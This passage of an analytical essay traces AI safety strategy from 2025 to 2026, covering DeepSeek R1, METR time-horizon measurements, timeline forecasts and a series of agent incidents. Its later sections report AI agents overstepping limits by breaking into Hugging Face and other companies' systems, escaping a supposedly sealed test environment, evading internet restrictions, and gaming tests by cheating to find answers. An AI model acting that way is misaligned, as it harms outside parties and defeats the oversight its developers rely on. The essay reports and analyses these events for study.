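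Limits on chips still restrict how widely someone can use a model. Heim and Huang estimated that AI companies use 60–80% of their computing power to run models for users. A government needs many chips to watch a whole population, but a person who wants help with one attack needs very few. Chip controls therefore address military competition better than misuse by individuals, one of the main dangers that AI safety organisations worry about.

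R1's open weights made that danger harder to manage. DeepSeek could not monitor or cut off people who ran their own copies, as a company can when its model runs only on its own servers. Guo and colleagues warn that further training could remove R1's protections, and that users could trick the model into giving dangerous instructions. In their own tests, they found its built-in safety moderate, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o. People had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

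Heim and Huang concluded that governments also had to build defences against harmful uses of AI, because its abilities would spread whatever governments did. This argument also predates R1. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed the spread of capable models among the main problems for regulators. In 2024, Jamie Bernardi, Heim and others published a paper on how societies could adapt when they can no longer keep an AI ability contained. Later events have supported the argument. DeepSeek continued to release open models, including its V4 series in 2026, and other Chinese companies did the same. If open models trail the frontier by months rather than years, safeguards that only the leading companies apply give everyone else only months to prepare.

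### The change of government

DeepSeek can't have caused the revocation of Biden's order, because the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, when few people in Washington had heard of DeepSeek. Other setbacks for AI safety also came earlier. The draft forum post on safety washing traces these setbacks to the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023. Sunak, who had founded Britain's AI Safety Institute, lost an election in July 2024. That September, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm.

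The next international summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, gave safety less prominence than the Bletchley Park summit had. The French organisers had removed safety from the title and made it one of five themes. JD Vance, the new US vice-president, told delegates he was there to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Britain's government complained that the declaration did not sufficiently address national security, and three days after the summit it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

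R1 may have strengthened this mood. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and Vance spoke three weeks after its release. But the new administration had come to office promising less regulation and more American AI, so R1 at most gave it another argument for what it already planned to do.

### Which causes people named

*AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, which Leicht wrote after Vance's speech, makes the most detailed case for abandoning the old approach to policy, and it does not mention DeepSeek. Leicht argues that the methods of 2023 worked because politicians knew how little they understood about AI. Experts could explain the technology and warn about its risks in the same meeting, as they had with Sunak. By 2025 politicians believed they understood AI, and could easily find out which side an expert had taken over SB 1047.

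Leicht also thought AI safety lacked the usual means of getting politicians to act. Voters supported regulation in polls but rarely made it a priority. Republicans associated AI safety with Biden, while Democrats had hardly defended it after Vance's speech. Its demands were too great to pass quietly with support from both parties. He warned against renaming safety as security without deciding which of the 2023 demands to give up. He also advised against using political capital on state laws, because opponents would blame the movement for every unpopular provision.

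Leicht's diagnosis fits the events of early 2025, but his advice about state laws has held up less well. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the disclosure law that Berger and Oehlsen praised. Leicht could reply that such laws make it harder to win over a Republican government in Washington, the government that matters most to the largest companies.

The forum essay from late January does name DeepSeek as one of seven developments that together made many existing plans obsolete. The others were shorter timelines, Trump's presidency, reasoning models like o1, enormous spending on data centres, companies' growing use of their best models in-house, and how rarely news about AI mentioned extinction risk. The essay predates the Paris summit, so the summit can't have been among the causes. The table matches the essay's main recommendations with the developments behind them.

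| Recommended change | Development behind it |
|---|---|
| Prefer work that will pay off within a few years | Shorter timelines |
| Stop planning around British and European rules or a national version of SB 1047 | Trump's presidency |
| Write proposals that Republicans might support | Trump's presidency |
| Expect slightly less from controls on computing power | DeepSeek, and a clearer and quicker path to advanced AI |
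| Don't rely on a large American lead, and give international agreement more weight | DeepSeek, and the risk that China steals American models |
| Cover in-house use in regulation, and consider working at a leading company | Companies keeping their best models to themselves |
| Put more effort into public communication | Little attention to extinction risk in the news |

DeepSeek accounts for parts of two rows of the table. The author called the change on computing power small, and stressed that more computing power still produces a better model. One commenter thought the previous year's events had contradicted several of the author's claims. He wrote that open models had moved closer to the frontier and that researchers outside the companies were mostly in a better position than those inside. DeepSeek's releases counted against the advice to join a large company, because they gave outsiders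 a strong model to study.

These essays recommend changes of plan, which is weaker evidence of a change in strategy than a new budget or a reorganised staff. The clearest change an organisation began in these weeks was Anthropic's revision of its scaling policy. The company's stated reasons included the turn in US politics but not competition from China. Britain renamed its institute for domestic political and national security reasons, and the institute kept testing models.

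DeepSeek probably had its largest effect on two assumptions, that China was years behind and that the most capable models would stay under a few companies' control. Even those assumptions would have changed within months without it, since Alibaba already had an open reasoning model and other companies were working on theirs. Most of the arguments that strategists used afterwards had been published before the release. Fourteen months before R1, Heim and his co-authors had explained how cheaper training spreads AI abilities, and Amodei had been tracking the trend since 2020. A planner who had taken that work seriously in 2023 would have had little to revise in January 2025 because of DeepSeek, though the election would have required many changes.

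## 2025–2026: measured task lengths and revised timeline forecasts

In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, METR published a way to express an AI system's capabilities as a length of time. Forecasters were building on it within weeks. They could not have learned from a product launch how fast that length was growing, so METR's measurement is the strongest recent evidence that research can change what people in AI safety believe. It is harder to establish whether it also changed what they did.

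### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. The 170 tasks ranged from picking the shell script out of a list of four files, which takes a person about three seconds, to jobs of up to 30 hours. Specialists with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. The researchers defined a task's length as the average time of the people who completed it, and estimated the length of the 21 tasks for which they had no human times. Each AI system tried each task about eight times.

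AI systems usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each system's results. The chance of completing a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of the task for a person, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Suppose a system has a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86. It will complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. That gap is typical, since the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon.

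The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Over that period it doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If that rate continued, AI would be able to complete half of month-long software tasks (167 working hours) sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The idea came from desk research. Kwa and colleagues credit it to the researcher Richard Ngo and note similar concepts in work by Carlsmith and Cotra. Cotra's 2020 forecast depended on a horizon length she had to guess. METR found a version of the idea that people could measure.

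Thomas Kwa explained in a post for METR (2026) that the horizon measures the amount of human labour an AI can replace half the time, not how long the AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. The horizon also depends on which people are timed. On METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI systems' results matched the contractors' times better. An AI with a one-hour horizon can therefore do what takes a skilled newcomer an hour, which may take someone who knows the code only a few minutes. AI systems also did worse on messier tasks, such as those without clear feedback, though they improved on these at a similar rate.

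### A faster trend on new tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The table gives the doubling time in days.

| Models released | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196, using the original estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

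Progress was faster after 2024 on both sets of tasks, so the acceleration doesn't depend on the new tasks. But the expanded set made progress over the same years look about 20% faster. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The difference between the original headline figure of 196 days and the new one of 89 days therefore reflects both faster AI progress and a change in the test.

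The estimates for the best systems rest on few tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. *How to game the METR plot* noted that the original set had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range where the leading systems of 2025 progressed. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

Another problem, identified in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), is that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated progress between GPT-4, which had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached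 an hour in February 2025. It can't explain why the best horizon then rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling about every four months, because that entire rise was above the 2-to-30-minute range.

Long extrapolations are much less reliable. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four differently shaped curves to the data and found that they fitted equally well. AI would reach a time horizon of 125 years between 2031 and 2033 with steady exponential growth, but could reach it as early as 2028 with one kind of accelerating growth. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting error, fixed that March, that had inflated some recent estimates.

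METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that AI systems had nearly saturated even the expanded task set, so METR was running out of hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the test before it was published.

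### 80,000 Hours and *AI 2027*

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, announced in March 2025 that it would focus on helping the transition to AGI go well, mainly because AGI might arrive by 2030. It had ranked AI as its most pressing problem for years, but had also given a lot of attention to other causes. This was a change in strategy because it changed what the staff worked on. METR's paper probably didn't cause it, because the paper came out the same month and an organisation takes longer than that to choose a new focus. The speed of AI progress and other people's shorter forecasts are more likely causes.

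In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates coding and then AI research, and has superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In one ending AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down in time to keep control. One version of the accompanying forecasting model extended METR's trend.

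The date in *AI 2027*'s title predates METR's paper, though. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since 2022, but had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. METR's trend helped the authors defend a date they had reached largely by judgement.

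By the authors' count, almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it, which is the best evidence that it reached a senior official. But he also wondered whether the United States could risk pausing if China didn't, and the administration went on promoting faster development. Reading the scenario may have made him take the subject more seriously without changing any policy.

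Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to AI Futures Project, the research group he leads. The scenario *AI 2027* had made him well known, which probably helped him get the invitation. The hearing took place less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack may explain why senators wanted a witness on AI.

### Why two forecasters kept changing their dates

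Kokotajlo and Lifland have published unusually full records of their forecasts, so readers can separate the causes of each change. Their two milestones are an automated coder and AGI. An automated coder is an AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The December column below covers changes since April 2025.

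| | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | AGI: from 2028 to December 2030 | Automated coder: from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Slightly earlier |
| Lifland's median | AGI: from 2031 to January 2035 | Automated coder: from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Slightly earlier |
| New model results | 80% horizons grew more slowly than expected | Three new models stayed on the fast trend | AI progressed at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027* |
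| New test suite | None | METR's expanded tasks | A new test of research judgement |
| Revised model or judgement | Most of the change | Kokotajlo required a shorter horizon | Two new forecasting methods |
| Changed definition | None for AGI | None | Forecasts now assume that nobody slows AI down |

By December 2025, the forecasters had rebuilt their model. With Lifland's estimates, the old version gave January 2027 for superhuman coding and the new one December 2031. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes about two of the five years' difference to a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding, one to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and one to recognising that research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. The remaining year came from revised estimates of other quantities. Slower growth in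 80% horizons accounted for 0.6 years of that, so new results from AI systems explain about an eighth of the total change.

Much of this was desk research correcting earlier desk research. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, whereas in practice each improvement is harder to find than the last. The forecasters hadn't noticed this assumption. The model also contained a bug, and an outside critic who went through the code in 2025 had found further mistakes, several of which the forecasters acknowledged.

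Lifland's and Kokotajlo's personal forecasts moved less than the model's because neither man had fully trusted the old model. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 in July, after corrections to the old model and a METR trial of programmers, and then to 2035 because of early results from the new model. Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 in August after a conversation with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and later to 2030 because AI seemed to be progressing more slowly than in the scenario. Several newspapers made the change look bigger by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one.

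**April 2026.** Three months later the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons but doesn't say how much each contributed. The forecasters had adopted METR's expanded tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

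A simple exponential gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. Three years is about 6,000 working hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so reaching three years would take about 12.3 doublings. That is 68 months at 5.5 months per doubling, or 49 months at 4. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings and brings the total down to 43 months. The faster doubling time therefore shortens the forecast by about 19 months and the lower requirement by about 6. If the requirement is lowered first, those reductions become 16 and 9 months. Kokotajlo's median moved by less than the combined total because the full model already included accelerating growth, but the lower requirement probably explains between a quarter and a third of the change.

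Kokotajlo made that cut on judgement, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. No measurement showed that a one-year horizon would be enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions no such cut for Lifland, whose median moved by a similar amount, so the change they shared must have come mostly from the faster trend. A reader of the update inferred that the forecasts were quite sensitive to how impressive new models seemed, and one of the authors agreed.

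Even the faster trend was partly a result of the new test. The doubling time since 2023 was 5.4 months on METR's original tasks and 4.3 months on the expanded ones, close to the forecasters' old and new estimates. The forecasters also cited the new models' results and their own further analysis, so the change of test doesn't fully explain the revision. But someone who followed METR's trend since 2023 would have made most of the same revision without results from any new models.

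**August 2026.** AI Futures Project wanted to depend less on METR's time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. It added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. The uplift method assumes that the gain, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would give an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

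All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters chose most of the inputs themselves and acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views. The current uplift is especially uncertain. The low end of a recent METR study was about 1.04, while Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the automated coder would be 33 months away if today's uplift is 1.2, and 13 months away if it is 4.

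In August, the forecasters also specified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some had already assumed this and others had not thought much about it, so the August medians aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

After these revisions, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was only about a year later than it had been when *AI 2027* came out. The changes had little visible effect on his group's work, and it kept writing scenarios and policy proposals whether its forecasts moved later or earlier. Similarly, Cotra's ten-year revision in 2022 had hardly affected Open Philanthropy's budget.

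### The 2026 expert panel

Most experts outside this circle expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, AI had to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

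These dates can't be compared directly with the 2047 estimate that AI Impacts got from machine learning researchers in 2023, because the two surveys asked different people about different achievements. The similar numbers therefore don't show that experts ignored three years of progress. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating the pace of AI. The panel did not draw the same conclusions from METR's trend as Kokotajlo did.

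### What people knew only because someone measured it

METR's tests count as empirical studies, though one could argue that they only record events, since METR does not make the models and its trend would have stopped if companies had stopped releasing them in 2025. It is more useful to ask what people would have believed if nobody had run the tests.

Even without a benchmark, they would still have noticed that AI was getting better at coding. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. But Kwa and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that progress had sped up in 2024, so people who followed the measurements had months of warning.

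Impressions of individual models can also mislead. On its original tasks, METR measured a horizon of 138 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 94 minutes for o3, released four months earlier. On the expanded tasks, the horizons were 214 and 121 minutes. Yet many users found GPT-5 disappointing, and some commentators took it as a sign that progress was stalling.

In the METR trial that helped to change Lifland's mind in July 2025, sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet they believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Interviews or the tools' sales figures would have given the wrong answer. The result was soon out of date. In a later METR study, the tools appeared to speed programmers up slightly, and METR thought this was an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were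 less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

Time horizons are becoming harder to measure because it takes longer to write long tasks and to time people doing them. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some models late or not at all because its capacity is limited. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027. When Metavert checked METR's page in October 2026, the last logged update was five months old.

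## 2026: agent incidents and the calls to slow development

During 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of companies that nobody had asked them to attack. By December, both developers had paused some of their work and were calling for slower progress. The year looks like the clearest case of shocks changing AI safety strategy, although the developers also gave reasons unconnected with the incidents, and some of their new positions date from before July.

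### July and August: the attack and the first pauses

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were largely trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers, and most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

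On 28 July employees of AI companies published a letter on "pacing the frontier". Amodei later used the phrase, and linked to the letter, in his own call for a slowdown. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) updated its first disclosure to say that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, were assessing the agents' behaviour. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed incidents in which Claude had left a supposedly sealed test environment and entered the systems of three real companies (Digital Trends, *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*). Britain's AI Security Institute later documented more unauthorised online actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

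OpenAI changed its plans only after its agents had broken into another company, although it already had much of the relevant evidence and could have acted sooner. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

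On 18 August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning on models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI said it was tightening its safeguards because of the July attack and, separately, the abilities of its next model, Astra. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

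METR and Redwood, the outside investigators, released their 91-page analysis on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced its pause. The published analysis therefore can't have prompted the pause, though OpenAI may have heard the findings earlier. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the investigation didn't cover the warnings in May. The investigation influenced how people described the attack. Amodei cited it when he called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective".

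### September: new rules and a slower pace

On 9 September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out a new position for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asked Congress for mandatory safety rules covering the few companies with the most capable models, and endorsed four California bills. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills, and he said it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". He did not give the July attack as a reason, but he also wanted companies to notify anyone whose protected systems their models had broken into, a rule that closely fits the attack. His title borrows Kingdon's term "policy window".

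Two days later, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui linked this to the incidents and also to resignations and public warnings by former researchers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July attack. It had done little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents behaving as badly could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

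He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei also argued that the 2023 proposal for a pause had "made little sense" because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 the models misbehaved in informative ways, and he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Supporters of the 2023 pause could reply that governments needed time too, whatever the models could do. Amodei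 now lists more time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down.

Amodei's views had been moving in this direction before July. In January he thought the right place to start was a law requiring companies to be open about their safety practices, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By June he was warning in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions moved far too slowly for AI. He also argued in that essay for giving governments the authority to intervene when companies deploy dangerous systems, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes. The same month, Anthropic said it would slow down if all its rivals did. The July attack therefore does more to explain the urgency of the September essay than the direction of its proposals.

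Altman endorsed the essay and promised to admit outside evaluators, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also said that pacing had already been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so the essay did not start the discussion there either.

OpenAI paused work again before the end of the month, this time including training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reports differ on the trigger. The Press Trust of India cited an incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training. The Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what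 it was authorised to do in internal tests.

### How fast was research speeding up?

Outsiders could not easily check Amodei's claim that AI was speeding up its own development. On 17 September, five days after his essay, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends partly on the judgement of the systems it describes.

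METR made a more independent estimate. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

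METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the contributions add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help, instead of twice the old pace. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later change. It added that improvement on easily checked tasks may overstate improvement in real work.

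Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Private evidence was already a problem when AI strategists circulated unpublished documents, but in this case the company being studied withheld the evidence.

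Many people still shortened their timelines after reading the assessment, according to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. Greenblatt, whose conversation with Kokotajlo had helped to change a forecast in 2025, had expected research to run only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster in 2026. thezvi thought they should not have been surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for its Opus 5.5 model. Carlsmith had made a similar complaint in 2023, when people were reacting to a chatbot rather than a measurement.

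The number also mattered for Anthropic's February scaling policy, which set a threshold of two years' progress in one year. Cotra, who had moved to METR, said that from her reading of the policy and the assessment, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed that threshold.

According to Anthropic, the July attack did not prompt the study. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had approached METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that this work began well before the commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate from it. Even so, the attack had made outside scrutiny more valuable to Anthropic by the time METR's team arrived.

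METR's tests of publicly available models supported the same conclusion. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. This complicates any plan to limit the pace of progress.

### November: a delay and a waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader requirement to pace development. As a speed limit, he recommended that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic would begin with a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit'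 on AI*.

Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving models' abilities to security, monitoring and similar work, and more than 100 other employees were moving, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

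A few hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. The table classifies the main decisions by the reasons the companies gave, except for the two late-September decisions, which it classifies by the reasons news agencies reported.

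| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stated or reported reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI paused some training | The July attack and Astra's abilities | Incident and internal measurement |
| 9 September | OpenAI backed mandatory rules and more state bills | A jump in capabilities | Internal measurement |
| 12 September | Amodei called for slower progress, and Anthropic promised to admit evaluators | AI-assisted research and the July attack | Internal measurement and incident |
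| Late September | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models | Further unauthorised actions by agents | Incident |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests before release | Internal measurement |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay in pretraining | Safeguards should be stronger before the next model | Older argument |
| 30 November | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait | AI may soon be able to build its successor | Internal measurement and older argument |
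| 30 November | OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence | People may be unable to control systems they can't understand | Older argument |

None of these decisions was based mainly on an outside investigation. Anthropic mentioned its delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, before METR had finished the assessment it published on 5 November. The finished assessment therefore could not have caused the delay, but METR's researchers were at the company by then, and their early impressions may have had some influence.

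The prospectus is also a reason to doubt the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk in October and to the public as safety leadership in November, eleven days after its shares began trading. No outsider had seen the original date, and Anthropic will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough. The company also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay. These points cast doubt on the size of the change, but Anthropic probably did delay the training run, because a misleading prospectus carries legal risk.

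Others thought the measures were too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, from early December, Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. A 14-day wait for each would add 12 weeks. The wait Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" he had hoped for in September. Both figures are upper limits, because a company could keep using its older models for research while it waited.

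METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. But thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have withheld full employee access from embedded evaluators to protect their trade secrets.

### How much of this was new?

Most of the ideas in these plans predate 2026. Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute called for halts to large training runs in 2023, and METR proposed scaling policies the same year. In 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that one demand at a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 was that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else did too. Anthropic's pledge in June had much the same condition. The similarity doesn't show that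 the protesters persuaded Anthropic, but the idea was already public four months before the attack.

Outside testing was also established practice by then, dating from the tests of GPT-4 in 2023. Amodei modeled his proposal for evaluators who stay inside a company on bank supervision. His third step, an international agreement that countries can verify, had precedents in research such as Shavit's 2023 proposal to inspect the records kept on chips.

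The waiting period is less familiar, but it addresses the intelligence explosion Bostrom described. OpenAI's limits on superintelligence build on more recent research. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company wants to set thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Perplexity is calculated from the loss that the 2020 scaling laws predict, so it is no better than that loss as a guide to a model's dangerous abilities.

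Even the behaviour behind the July attack had a long history. To explain how its agents had tried to cheat, OpenAI used a decade-old example of an AI that circled in a boat-racing game collecting points instead of finishing the race. The incidents of 2026 provided new evidence that this failure could harm people outside the laboratory.

### Leaders who did not change course

Trump also knew about the incidents, and he rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Musk endorsed the September essay. He thought companies could keep new abilities from the public, but that research itself was unlikely to slow.

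The US government did accept some milder measures. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it commits the companies to police themselves through steps such as internal controls and outside auditors, and it has no legal force. Amodei thought it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That month the White House also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The incidents probably made both measures easier to agree on, but Trump's aim of staying ahead of China ruled out any measures that would slow American companies.

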